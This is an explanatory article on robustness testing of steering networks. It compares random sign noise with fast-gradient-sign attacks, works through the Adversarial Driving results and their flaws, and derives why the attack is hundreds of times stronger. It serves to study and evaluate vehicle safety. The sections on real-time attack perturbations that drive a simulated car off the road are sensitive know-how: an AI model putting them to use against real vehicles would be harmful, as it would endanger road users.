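# Random noise and gradient-directed perturbations in robustness tests of driving models

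## Driving models, perturbations and the two tests

A driving model is a neural network that turns camera images, sometimes together with other inputs such as the vehicle's speed, into steering, speed or a planned path. Camera images are imperfect and people can tamper with them, so engineers want to know how far the output moves when they add a small change, called a perturbation, to the image. One test adds random noise. Another adds a gradient-directed perturbation, which uses the network's weights to compute which way to change each pixel so that the output moves as far as possible. The two can have very different effects even when they change every pixel by the same amount. In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) measured a difference in effect of about 240 times on one steering network.

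### A network that steers

The standard example of a driving model comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters) trained to steer from a single front-facing camera. The network takes in an image and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so a right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02. The team used 1/r rather than r because r is infinite when the car drives straight, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero, from negative values for left turns to positive values for right turns.

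Each training example paired a video frame with the human driver's steering at that moment. By late March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the footage in which the driver stayed in lane and sampled it at ten frames per second. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's steering value and the desired one. Good human driving contains few examples of getting back on course, so the team added images shifted and rotated to look as if the car had strayed, each with a steering value that would bring it back within two seconds. The network learned only from steering values, without labels for lane markings or road edges.

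NVIDIA used the name PilotNet for its network in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), and many robustness experiments have since used networks of this type. Networks called "the NVIDIA model" vary in size. The 2016 original had about 250,000 weights. The version that Wu and colleagues attacked has about 2.9 million, going by their list of layers, and outputs a steering value between −1 (left) and 1 (right). The one that Deng, Zheng and colleagues built in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) has 6.3 million. A robustness figure for one of these networks may not hold for the others.

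Driving systems now also include multi-camera planners and vision-language-action models. Multi-camera planners combine images from several cameras and output a path. Vision-language-action models combine images with language, such as a written instruction, and output driving actions or paths. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's move towards both.

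### When a steering output counts as a failure

Most early work on perturbations dealt with classification, the prediction of one of a fixed set of labels. Failure is easy to recognise there, as when a network labels a handwritten 3 as a 7. Steering is a regression task, in which the network predicts a value on a continuous scale, so there is no wrong label to identify failure. Wu and colleagues point out that if a perturbation moves a steering network's output from 1.00 to 0.99, the car will hardly behave differently. Few people would call that a failure. The tester therefore has to decide how large a change, between 0.01 and a full swing of the wheel, counts as one.

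Deng and colleagues call this line the adversarial threshold. They count an attack as successful if the model's outputs on the original and perturbed images differ by more than the threshold, which they set at 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. They chose that value because the success rates of all five attacks they tried began to fall once the threshold reached 0.3, and because a steering deviation of that size could add up to a significant displacement of the vehicle. The first reason concerns the strength of the attacks rather than driving, so a tester who uses 0.3 for another vehicle is using a value based partly on those five attacks. Deng and colleagues say that the value could change to suit real-world needs.

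The choice of threshold strongly affects the failure rate. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) computed a single perturbation for each video clip, called a universal perturbation, and added it to every frame. Their targets included CILRS, a network that outputs both steering and acceleration. They counted failures at four steering thresholds, averaging over seven simulated clips. The share of images that failed was 96.3% at 3.5 degrees, 89.5% at 14 degrees, 76.5% at 21 degrees and 45.4% at 28 degrees. The model and the attack were the same at every threshold, so a failure rate means very little if its threshold isn't reported.

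Recasting steering as classification still requires a threshold, which is built into the labels. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) posed the task both ways, and its classification version cut the scaled steering angle at 0.15 to get the labels left, straight and right. A change from 0.14 to 0.16 then counts as a failure, while a change from −0.14 to 0.14 does not, even though it is fourteen times as large.

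A tester can also omit the threshold and report the mean absolute deviation, which is the average size of the change in output, ignoring its sign. This distinguishes small effects from large ones but doesn't show which of them matter on the road. Wu and colleagues add the relative criterion that an attack on a regression model should change the output more than random noise does on average. This is sensible for comparing attacks but weak as a definition of failure, because where noise changes the steering by 0.002, a deviation of 0.003 would count as a failure.

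All of these measures need a reference point, which in the experiments of Deng, Wu and Zhang is the model's own output on the unperturbed image. Wu and colleagues had little choice, since no human steering record exists for a car while the model is driving it. With this reference, a model that steers badly on clean images can still show small deviations.

### Pixel values, budgets and gradients

A network receives a colour image as a list of numbers, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. The input dimension d is the length of this list. Wu and colleagues use images 160 pixels high and 320 wide, so d = 160 × 320 × 3 = 153,600. A perturbation δ is another list of the same length, which the tester adds to the image value by value. Some software rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which turns a change of 8 into 8/255, or about 0.03, so readers need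 to know the pixel scale to interpret the size of a perturbation.

The budget ε is the largest perturbation size that the tester allows. Testers commonly measure size by either the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squared changes.

In an invented example, a toy steering model takes as input a grey image of four pixels, each with one value. It multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

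| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Steering output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 120 | 80 | 200 | 40 | 0.520 |
| Weight | 0.003 | −0.001 | 0.002 | −0.004 | |
| Perturbation A | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 | 0.519 |
| Perturbation B | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0.540 |

On the clean image the output is 0.36 − 0.08 + 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.52, a turn to the right. Perturbation A has an L∞ norm of 2, its largest single change, and an L2 norm of √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3. Perturbation B also has an L∞ norm of 2, but its L2 norm is √16 = 4. A tester with an L∞ budget of 2 may therefore use either perturbation, but an L2 budget of 3 allows only A. The two norms differ much more in real images, where changing all 153,600 values by 1 gives an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 392.

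The gradient lists how much the output changes per unit change in each input value. In the toy model it is the row of weights, so raising pixel 1 by one raises the output by 0.003, and raising pixel 4 by one lowers it by 0.004. The effect of a perturbation is the sum of its changes, each multiplied by the matching entry of the gradient. For A this gives 0.006 + 0.001 + 0 − 0.008 = −0.001, because the contributions nearly cancel. Each change in B has the same sign as the matching gradient entry, so every contribution is positive and the total is 0.006 + 0.002 + 0.004 + 0.008 = 0.020. No other perturbation within an L∞ budget of 2 changes this model's output more. B is an example of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest way to construct a gradient-directed perturbation. Its random counterpart, random sign noise, also changes every value by exactly ε but picks each sign at random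 with equal probability.

In a real network, unlike the toy, the gradient changes from image to image, and multiplying and adding gives only an approximation, which is good for small changes and can be poor for large ones.

Computing the gradient directly requires knowledge of the network's structure and weights, which is called white-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly, as an attacker having full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. In black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access covers the range between. NIST grants that full knowledge is a very strong assumption about an attacker, but defends it as a way of testing against the worst case. A developer testing its own model already has the weights,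 while an outside assessor may have to negotiate for them. Tests with random noise require only the ability to run the model.

### Recorded images and moving vehicles

Both kinds of perturbation can be added to recorded images or to the camera feed of a vehicle that the model is driving. In an open-loop test, the tester plays back recorded images and compares the model's outputs, which have no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the real or simulated vehicle and so change the next camera image. *AD$^2$* (2026) lists "offline" and "online" as other names for these tests, and Wu and colleagues use the same words for their attacks.

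Open-loop tests need few resources and are easy to repeat. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that they cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover, because a model's errors do not affect the scenes that follow. On the road, each scene depends partly on the driver's earlier actions, including mistakes. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) argues for closed-loop testing on this basis, but notes that safety restricts such tests to simulation. Wu and colleagues partly avoided this restriction by also attacking a small wheeled robot.

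The 2016 NVIDIA project already had a closed-loop test, built from recorded video. The simulator gave the network a frame and used the resulting steering command in a model of the car's motion to calculate the car's new position. It then shifted the next recorded frame to approximate the view from that position, and repeated the cycle. When the simulated car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. Bojarski and colleagues counted each intervention as six seconds of human driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds meant that the network had driven 90% of the time. Failure in this test also depends on a threshold, but a reader can judge one metre of road far more easily than 0.3 on a steering scale.

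### Two questions a tester may ask

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, list several causes of ordinary noise: Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, which scatters stray bright and dark dots, can come from bit errors. No one chooses this noise to target a particular network. A tester may want to know how often such noise causes a failure, or whether any perturbation within the budget causes one, however unlikely it is to arise by chance. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe this as the contrast between average-case and worst-case performance.

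Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, states both questions formally for classifiers, where a failure is a changed label. For a steering network f, a changed label becomes a deviation above a threshold τ. With x for the clean image, the first question is then about the size of a probability,

$$P_{\delta \sim D}\big(\,|f(x+\delta) - f(x)| > \tau\,\big),$$

where D is the distribution from which the noise comes. The second has a yes-or-no answer:

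$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} |f(x+\delta) - f(x)| > \tau\,?$$

The first answer depends on D, so a tester who draws the noise from another distribution may get a different probability. The second answer depends instead on the budget and the norm that defines it. A model may fail on only one noise draw in a billion, a rate many engineers would accept from a camera in poor light, and the answer to the second question would still be yes.

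Which question is more worth testing depends on the risks that concern the tester. Zhao argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for systems in benign surroundings, where keeping the risk of failure below an acceptable level is enough, and ties the worst case mainly to security against deliberate attack. Random tests address the first question by drawing many perturbations from D and counting the failures. Gradient-directed tests address the second by searching within the budget for the perturbation that moves the output furthest.

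## A worked comparison on a steering network

In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu and colleagues tested one steering network with both an attack and random noise of exactly the same size, which makes the experiment a good one to work through in detail. The first version of the paper, from March 2021, is a short demonstration paper with a single line of results for random noise. The revision, which contains the matched comparison and the gap of about 240 times, appeared at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in 2023, according to Wu, Yunas and colleagues' code page, *Attacking End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2023).

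### The network and its training

Wu and colleagues worked in three settings: a driving simulator that Udacity, an education company, built for an online course; the Gazebo robotics simulator; and a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot 3. They recorded about 8,000 images of human driving in the Udacity simulator and 12,000 in each of the other two settings, and trained a separate network for each. The published tables cover only the Udacity simulator, which they chose because other researchers can repeat an experiment there more easily than on a robot.

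All three networks have the same structure, which follows NVIDIA's design. Five convolutional layers turn the 160 × 320 colour image into 27,456 numbers. Four fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, reduce these to 100, 50, 10 and then one steering value. The first fully connected layer holds about 95% of the network's 2.9 million weights. The published list of layers contains a misprint. It gives the output of the fifth convolutional layer as 13 × 13 × 24, which is only 4,056 numbers. The correct size must be 13 × 33 × 64, which matches the 27,456 inputs to the next layer.

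On clean images, the steering value stayed between −1 and 1. The network does not enforce these limits, and the stronger attacks pushed the output past them.

### Noise and attack of equal size

The attack is the fast gradient sign method with one change. In its original form, for classifiers, FGSM uses the gradient of the training loss, which the attacker can compute only with the correct answer to hand. No such answer exists while the model is driving, so Wu and colleagues used the gradient of the steering output f(x) itself:

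$$\delta_{\text{right}} = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x f(x)\big), \qquad \delta_{\text{left}} = -\,\epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x f(x)\big).$$

A perturbation that raises the output steers the car right, and reversing its every sign steers the car left. Wu and colleagues call this the image-specific attack because it needs a new gradient for every frame. The attack ran at 20 to 30 frames per second on an ordinary Intel processor and at 600 to 700 on a graphics card, which is fast enough to perturb the camera images while the car drives.

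The team compared the attack with random sign noise at the same ε, so each of the 153,600 values changes by exactly ε in both tests. The two perturbations differ only in their pattern of plus and minus signs. They have the same L∞ norm (ε), the same L2 norm (about 392ε), and the same value for any other norm that depends only on the sizes of the changes. The result therefore cannot be due to a choice of norm that favours the attack.

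The comparison also included a universal perturbation computed from a driving record. This perturbation matches the noise less closely in size. The budget ε caps its largest change, but many values may change by less, so its L2 norm can be smaller than that of the noise. Any such difference puts the universal perturbation at a disadvantage.

### What happened to the steering output

The table gives the mean absolute deviation of the steering value over 800 attacks at each budget. The ratios of effects follow by division.

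| ε | Random sign noise | Image-specific attack | Ratio to noise | Universal perturbation | Ratio to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.1448 | 724 | 0.0373 | 187 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.4779 | 239 | 0.1109 | 55 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.7329 | 153 | 0.1294 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 1.4895 | 99 | 0.1131 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 2.4469 | 88 | 0.1275 | 4.6 |

The steering scale is 2 units wide. At ε = 1, random noise moved the output by a thousandth of that width on average, while the image-specific attack moved it by 0.48, almost a quarter of the width. In the Udacity driving recordings that Deng and colleagues used, a model that always predicted zero had a root mean squared error of 0.207, so the typical size of a steering value was about 0.2. The attack's average deviation was more than twice that, but this comparison gives only a sense of scale because the recordings are not the simulator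 runs.

At ε = 0.1, the weakest image-specific attack moved the steering by 0.1448, about five times as far as random noise did with a budget 80 times larger (ε = 8). Even the universal perturbation at ε = 0.1 moved the steering slightly further than that noise did.

The ratio of 724 is imprecise because Wu and colleagues report the noise deviation at ε = 0.1 to only one significant digit, as 0.0002. The true value could lie anywhere between 0.00015 and 0.00025, which puts the ratio between about 580 and 965. At ε = 1 the same calculation gives a range of 233 to 245, so the figure of about 240 is safer to quote.

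The ratio of the image-specific attack's effect to the noise's effect fell from about 724 at ε = 0.1 to 88 at ε = 8, so any quoted ratio should include its ε. Over that range, the effect of the noise grew more than a hundredfold, while the effect of the attack grew about seventeenfold, partly because the gradient predicts the network's behaviour well only for small changes.

Wu and colleagues confirm that the attacks in the last two rows, at ε = 4 and ε = 8, could push the output outside the steering scale of −1 to 1. The average deviation of 2.4469 is wider than the whole scale, but a car cannot turn its wheels past full lock. If the outputs had to stay within the scale, the deviation could never exceed 2, and the ratio at ε = 8 could be at most 72, or about 36 for a car that was driving straight, with a clean output near zero. The figures for large budgets therefore describe the network's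 output better than they describe how a vehicle could steer.

### Why the universal perturbation levels off

Raising the budget ε above 2 did not increase the effect of the universal perturbation, which was 0.1294 at ε = 2 and 0.1275 at ε = 8. The effect of the noise grew almost sixfold over the same range. Wu and colleagues attribute the universal perturbation's lack of increase to using one pattern for every image, since a stronger pattern may raise the output further on some images and lower it on others. They say a larger ε makes the output more variable but leaves the mean absolute deviation stable.

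This explanation seems incomplete because the mean absolute deviation ignores sign. If a stronger perturbation pushed some outputs further right and others further left, both movements would raise the average.

A more likely cause is the rule for building the pattern. The procedure went through the images of a driving record, adjusted the perturbation only where the output did not yet have the desired sign, and moved on as soon as it did. On a nearly straight road the clean output is close to zero, and a deviation of around 0.1 is often enough to change its sign. Once the pattern could do that for most images, the procedure made few further adjustments. The budget only sets a maximum, so the universal perturbation may have stayed well below it at ε = 4 and ε = 8, whereas the random noise always used its whole budget.

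Two other results fit this reading. In their 2021 version, Wu and colleagues built universal perturbations with different settings, including an L2 limit of 10, and got average deviations of 0.10 and 0.11, close to the later plateau. Zhang and colleagues used a procedure that rewards every increase in deviation, and their universal perturbations moved the steering of the CILRS network by 29.2 degrees on average, with budgets of only 2 and 5. The two groups attacked different networks, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the plateau near 0.13 probably comes from Wu and colleagues' procedure and would not hold for universal perturbations in general.

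A tester can check for this problem by reporting both the perturbation's actual size and the size the budget allowed. If the largest change in the ε = 8 pattern was 2, that row repeats the ε = 2 test, and the difference between 0.1131 and 0.1294 would be a rough measure of the variation between runs, which the paper reports nowhere else.

### What the vehicle did

The image-specific attack at ε = 1 made the simulated car drive off the road within several seconds, to the left or right as the attacker chose. Random noise of the same size had little effect on the driving, and the plotted steering values are almost the same with and without it.

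The universal perturbation made the car hard to control at sharp corners. Its leftward version lowered the output, so the car had trouble turning right, and the rightward version made it hard to turn left. Wu and colleagues call this a stealth attack because the change in steering is slight. In the 2021 version, they argue that it matters because many traffic incidents come from a minor mistake at a critical moment. A deviation of 0.11 may not endanger a car on an empty straight road but may run it off the road in a tight bend.

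The revised paper's conclusion can mislead readers on this point. It attributes both the car's leaving its lane in a few seconds and the possible incidents at sharp corners to the image-agnostic (universal) attack. The results make clear that the image-specific attack took the car out of its lane that quickly.

The table measures the effect on the steering value precisely, but the evidence for the effect on driving is all descriptive. Wu and colleagues do not report how many runs they made, how fast the car was going, how long it took to leave the lane or how many corners it failed to take. They write that all three networks proved vulnerable, but their evidence for the Gazebo simulator is a demonstration video, and they give no figures for the robot.

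The table also doesn't show that the attack pushes the steering the same way on every frame. Noise with fresh random signs would push left on some frames and right on others, so many of the small errors would cancel. The gap between the car's paths under the attack and under noise could therefore be wider than the ratio of effects suggests.

### Flaws in the budget and the pixel scale

The experiment cannot have used the stated limit on perturbation size. Wu and colleagues write that the L2 norm of a perturbation should stay below 0.03, or 8/255, so that people do not notice it. With pixel values rescaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation with ε = 1 changes each value by 1/255 and has an L2 norm of 392/255, or about 1.54, which is 49 times the limit. Even the perturbation with ε = 0.1 is about five times the limit.

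The numbers are consistent if 8/255 is instead an L∞ budget, a limit on the change to any single pixel value, because it then equals ε = 8, the largest setting in the table. The mistake is easy to make, but it could badly mislead someone who copied it. A true L2 limit of 8/255, spread evenly over 153,600 values, changes each by only about 0.02 on the 0–255 scale, so a network could pass that test and still fail at ε = 1. The description of the universal perturbation has a similar fault: ε limits the L2 norm in the text but the L∞ norm in the step-by-step algorithm.

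The paper also does not state explicitly that ε is in units of the 0–255 scale. The best evidence that it is comes from a copy of the code, TrustAI's *Falsification Tool for Assessing the Robustness of End-to-End Controllers on Autonomous Vehicles*. Its instructions for adding a custom attack include an example that raises every pixel value by 1, and they describe the effect on the driving model as negligible. On a 0–1 scale, that change would turn the whole image white, and the effect would hardly be negligible.

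Raising every pixel value by 1 produces a perturbation with the same L∞ and L2 norms as random sign noise and FGSM at ε = 1. It brightens the picture very slightly and is a second example of a perturbation of this size that leaves the driving almost unchanged, although TrustAI gives no measurement.

If the scale does run from 0 to 255, the smallest budget, ε = 0.1, is too small a change for an ordinary camera image to store. These images use whole numbers, so rounding would erase it. The attack at this budget, which has the highest ratio in the table (724), could work only if the perturbed image reached the network unrounded.

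Wu and colleagues also do not say whether they add the perturbation before or after they crop, resize and recolour the camera image. If both perturbations are added at the same point, the comparison is fair at that point, but the size of the change that reaches the network's first layer may still differ from ε. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning Models*, Wu (2024) describes a later project on attacking machine-learning services over the internet and criticises earlier researchers for gaining an unfair advantage by adding perturbations before image encoding and preprocessing. A report on a steering test should also state the order of these steps.

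### How far the numbers can be trusted

Wu and colleagues give no error bars. This hardly affects the main finding, because ordinary sampling error would not produce a gap of 88 times or more. But it means readers cannot tell whether smaller differences are due to chance, such as the universal perturbation doing worse at ε = 4 than at ε = 2.

If each of the 800 attacks is one perturbed frame, together they cover only 27 to 40 seconds of driving at 20 to 30 frames per second. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so these are not 800 independent trials. The paper also does not report whether the noise and the attack were applied to the same frames. A car under attack soon points at the verge, where the network may respond differently, while a car under noise stays facing ordinary road. Replaying one fixed recording under both perturbations would ensure that they were compared on the same frames.

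The 2021 version shows how much the ratio depends on the noise. Over 1,000 attacks, Wu and colleagues found average deviations of 0.51 to the left and 0.52 to the right for the image-specific attack at ε = 1, close to the later 0.4779. The figure for random noise was 0.01, five times the later 0.0020. The ratio was therefore about 50 (between 34 and 105, allowing for rounding), compared with 239 in the revised table. Most of the difference comes from the noise, but the 2021 version doesn't report the size of the noise or how the team sampled it. Without those details, a ratio of effects is very hard to interpret.

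The 2021 version also lists relative deviations, which are best avoided for steering because they become very large whenever the clean output is close to zero, as it is on any straight road. The relative deviations were 69% for noise, 952% for the leftward attack and 2,405% for the rightward one, although the two attacks moved the steering by almost the same amount. The tables in the revised paper use only absolute deviations.

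The tables describe one trained network of one type, and networks can differ widely in how much an attack changes their steering. Zhang and colleagues report average steering errors of 29.2 degrees for CILRS and 25.6 degrees for the related network CILR, but only 3.54 degrees for MotionTransformer, which takes in information about movement between frames as well as the camera image. The attack did not alter the movement information, and the networks also had different training data, so the cause of the eightfold difference is unclear. The difference is still a good reason not to apply the figure of 240 to another model.

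*AD$^2$* makes a related criticism of the work of Deng and colleagues, whose models were simple and used only a front camera, and whose test counted steering deviations without checking whether they led to traffic violations. The table in *Adversarial Driving* has the same weaknesses, although the experimenters did at least observe the car's behavior.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its network follows a 2016 design. Nobody appears to have published a replication with the same network, noise and attack. Zhang and colleagues tested universal perturbations in 2026, but their comparison of five methods included FGSM and no random noise, so the ratio between the two cannot be computed from it. A replication would take few resources, because the code and simulator are public and the attack runs on an ordinary processor.

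## Why equal size does not give equal effect

At equal ε, random sign noise and FGSM differ only in the signs of their pixel changes. FGSM's small changes all push the steering in the same direction, while roughly half of the random changes push it left and half push it right, so they mostly cancel. With 153,600 pixel values, this cancellation is enough to make FGSM's effect on steering several hundred times larger than that of random noise.

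### Adding up and cancelling out

In the four-pixel toy model, FGSM with ε = 2 moved the output by 0.020. There are 16 ways to choose the signs of the four pixel changes, and the average absolute change in output across them is 0.009, so FGSM's effect is only about 2.2 times the average. Two of the 16 patterns (the FGSM pattern and its exact reverse) have the full effect, so random noise is as strong as the attack one time in eight. An image with 153,600 values also has two such patterns, but out of 2 to the power of 153,600.

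The same reasoning applies to a real network wherever its output is close to linear. Let g be the gradient at image x, with one entry for each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

FGSM sets each δ_i to ε times the sign of g_i. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the output rises by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1,$$

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values.

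Random sign noise sets δ_i to εs_i, where each s_i is a random sign. The change in output is ε times the sum of s_i g_i, which averages zero over many draws. Squaring the sum shows how large a single draw tends to be. The squared terms g_i² always survive, while the cross terms s_i s_j g_i g_j average zero, so the root mean square change is ε‖g‖₂. When many entries contribute, the sum is close to normally distributed, and the mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its root mean square. The mean absolute deviation under noise is therefore about 0.80 ε‖g‖₂, and

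$$\text{ratio of effects} \approx \frac{\epsilon\|g\|_1}{0.80\,\epsilon\|g\|_2} = 1.25\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The budget ε cancels, so a linear model has the same ratio at every budget.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the FGSM half of this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced the method. They considered a linear model with n inputs and weights of average absolute value m. FGSM changes the model's output by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear models, which became known as the linear explanation.

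"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also remarks that noise with zero mean will often have essentially no effect, because its expected contribution is zero. Only the signed average is zero, though, and a single draw still moves the output by about 0.80 ε‖g‖₂. The paper's experiments show that noise is a poor substitute for the attack in training. A network trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training with random sign noise of the same size as the attack lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM images lowered it to 17.9%.

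### How large the ratio can get

The ratio depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixel values. It is largest when every entry has the same absolute value, because ‖g‖₁ is then √d times ‖g‖₂. This gives a ceiling of

$$\sqrt{\pi d/2} \approx 491 \quad \text{for } d = 153{,}600.$$

When all 153,600 contributions are equal in size, FGSM adds them in the same direction, while random signs cancel most of them and leave an average net effect of only about 313 contributions in one direction or the other. Among gradients with the same L1 norm, the one with equal entries gives noise its smallest average effect, so for large d the ceiling on FGSM's advantage over noise holds whether or not the normal approximation does.

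The entries of a real gradient differ in size. If they follow a normal distribution centred on zero, ‖g‖₁ is about 0.80 √d ‖g‖₂. The two factors of 0.80 then cancel, and the ratio is √d, or about 392.

The ratio is much lower when the output depends on only a few pixels. Suppose k pixel values affect the steering equally and the rest have no effect. The table gives the ratio for several values of k, and an upper limit on the chance that one noise draw reaches a tenth of the FGSM effect.

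| Values that matter (k) | Ratio of effects | Limit on the chance of reaching a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 153,600 | 491 | 6 × 10⁻³³⁴ |
| 10,000 | 125 | 4 × 10⁻²² |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 13 | no useful limit |
| 10 | 4 | no useful limit |
| 1 | 1 | no useful limit |

With a single pixel value, no effects can cancel, so noise has as much effect as the attack. About 36,000 equally influential values, roughly a quarter of the image, would produce the ratio of 239 that Wu and colleagues measured at ε = 1. That seems plausible for a road scene, where much of the picture is sky or scenery.

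A higher camera resolution raises the ratio of the attack's effect to the noise's effect, though not necessarily by strengthening the attack. Suppose a new camera splits each pixel into four and the network averages them, so that each new value has a quarter of the old gradient. The gradient's L1 norm stays the same and its L2 norm halves. FGSM therefore moves the steering as far as before, but noise moves it half as far, so the ratio doubles.

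A tester needs the deviations themselves as well as the ratio, because a high ratio does not by itself make a network dangerous. Dividing every entry of the gradient by 100 would make the steering a hundred times less sensitive to both perturbations but leave the ratio unchanged.

### Why drawing more noise does not close the gap

An average could hide a few very bad draws. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, limits how bad they can be. For random signs in a linear model it gives

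$$P\Big(\Big|\epsilon\sum_i s_i g_i\Big| \ge t\Big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\epsilon^2\|g\|_2^2}\right).$$

Setting t to a tenth of the FGSM effect, 0.1 ε‖g‖₁, turns the right-hand side into

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|g\|_1^2}{200\,\|g\|_2^2}\right).$$

For a gradient with normally distributed entries, ‖g‖₁²/‖g‖₂² is 2d/π, or about 97,800. The exponent is then −489, so the chance is at most about 10⁻²¹².

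The steering network's measured ratio of 239 gives a less extreme limit. It means that ‖g‖₁ is about 191 times ‖g‖₂, so the exponent is about −182 and the limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁹, which is so small that no tester will ever see such a draw. By the same inequality, there is at least a 99% chance that the largest effect among a million independent draws on one image stays below 6.2 ε‖g‖₂, about 3% of the FGSM effect. Going from one draw to a million therefore raises the largest effect by a factor of about eight at most, while matching the FGSM effect would take a factor of 239.

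These figures apply when the network is linear within the budget and the signs are independent. Noise that moves whole patches of pixels together has far fewer independent signs, so its contributions cancel less.

### The gap as a distance

Most of the theory on this subject concerns classifiers. Researchers fix the change in output, usually a switch of label, and find how large a perturbation must be to cause it, rather than fixing the perturbation's size and recording the change. A steering test can likewise measure how large a perturbation must be to push the deviation past a threshold.

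When size is measured in the L2 norm, the smallest perturbation that changes a linear model's output by τ lies along the gradient g and has length τ/‖g‖₂. A perturbation in a random direction has only about 1/√d of its length along the gradient, so it must be about √d times longer to produce the same change. This ratio is the same whether the gradient is spread over all the pixels or concentrated in a few, because every direction is equally likely. In the L∞ comparison, the ratio does depend on how the gradient is spread, which is why the measured ratio for random sign noise can fall well below 491.

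In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved the √d result for two-class linear classifiers. They defined robustness to noise as the largest noise that changes the label in no more than a chosen share of draws. With that share set at 1% and d = 2,500, their linear classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest perturbation that could change its label, and their formulas limit this factor to about 34.

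The result was also tested on real images, using a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary) to tell handwritten fours from fives. The smallest label-changing perturbation had an average length of 0.08, while the tolerated noise had an average length of 0.97, about 12 times as much. MNIST images have d = 784 pixels, so √d is 28. Requiring 99% of noise draws to leave the label unchanged divides this by about 2.33, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 1% of the time, which gives a predicted ratio of 12.0. This is very close to the measured ratio, although the rounding of 0.08 means the measured ratio could be anywhere from 11.4 to 12.9. Two classifiers with curved polynomial boundaries had ratios of about 11 and 10.

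### Noise that is only slightly adversarial

A year later, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the analysis to nonlinear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers* and also studied the range between random noise and a full worst-case search. In their semi-random setting, the tester picks m of the d available directions at random, then looks for the smallest label-changing perturbation that combines only those directions. This is random noise of adjustable strength when m = 1 and the ordinary worst case when m = d.

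Fawzi and colleagues found that when a perturbation is restricted to m random directions in a d-dimensional input space, it must be about √(d/m) times longer than the unrestricted worst case to change the classifier's decision. This is because m random directions capture, on average, m/d of the gradient's squared length, and hence about √(m/d) of its length. Because of the square root, a search over a random 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only about ten times longer than the worst case. They concluded that a classifier highly vulnerable to worst-case perturbations is also vulnerable to noise that is almost entirely random.

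A tester who cannot compute the gradient can still run a much harder test than plain noise by combining random directions. In a linear model with a fixed L2 budget, the best combination of 100 random directions moves the output about 12.5 times as far as a single random draw does on average. For the steering network, that is still only about 2.5% of the worst-case change.

The result needs the boundary between two classes to be fairly flat. The 2016 paper measures curvature by fitting the largest possible ball against the boundary from either side. The curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere along the boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. If r is the distance from the image to the boundary, the condition is

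$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where ζ₂ is a constant close to 1 when m is at least 250 or so. A search over 1% of the directions therefore requires a radius of at least about 500 times r. For a single random direction in a 153,600-value image the radius must be more than 768,000 times r, and in fact far more, because ζ₂ is large when m = 1. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so a more curved boundary may still follow the √d rule, but the theorem then gives no assurance that it does.

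Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. Two were versions of LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and two were larger VGG networks trained on photographs. When m is a hundredth of d, the predicted factor is 10. The measured averages were 10.5 and 11.0 for the LeNets and 10.4 for each VGG network. Results for the LeNet trained on MNIST varied most between trials, which is unsurprising because MNIST images have 784 pixels, and a hundredth of that leaves only about eight directions to search.

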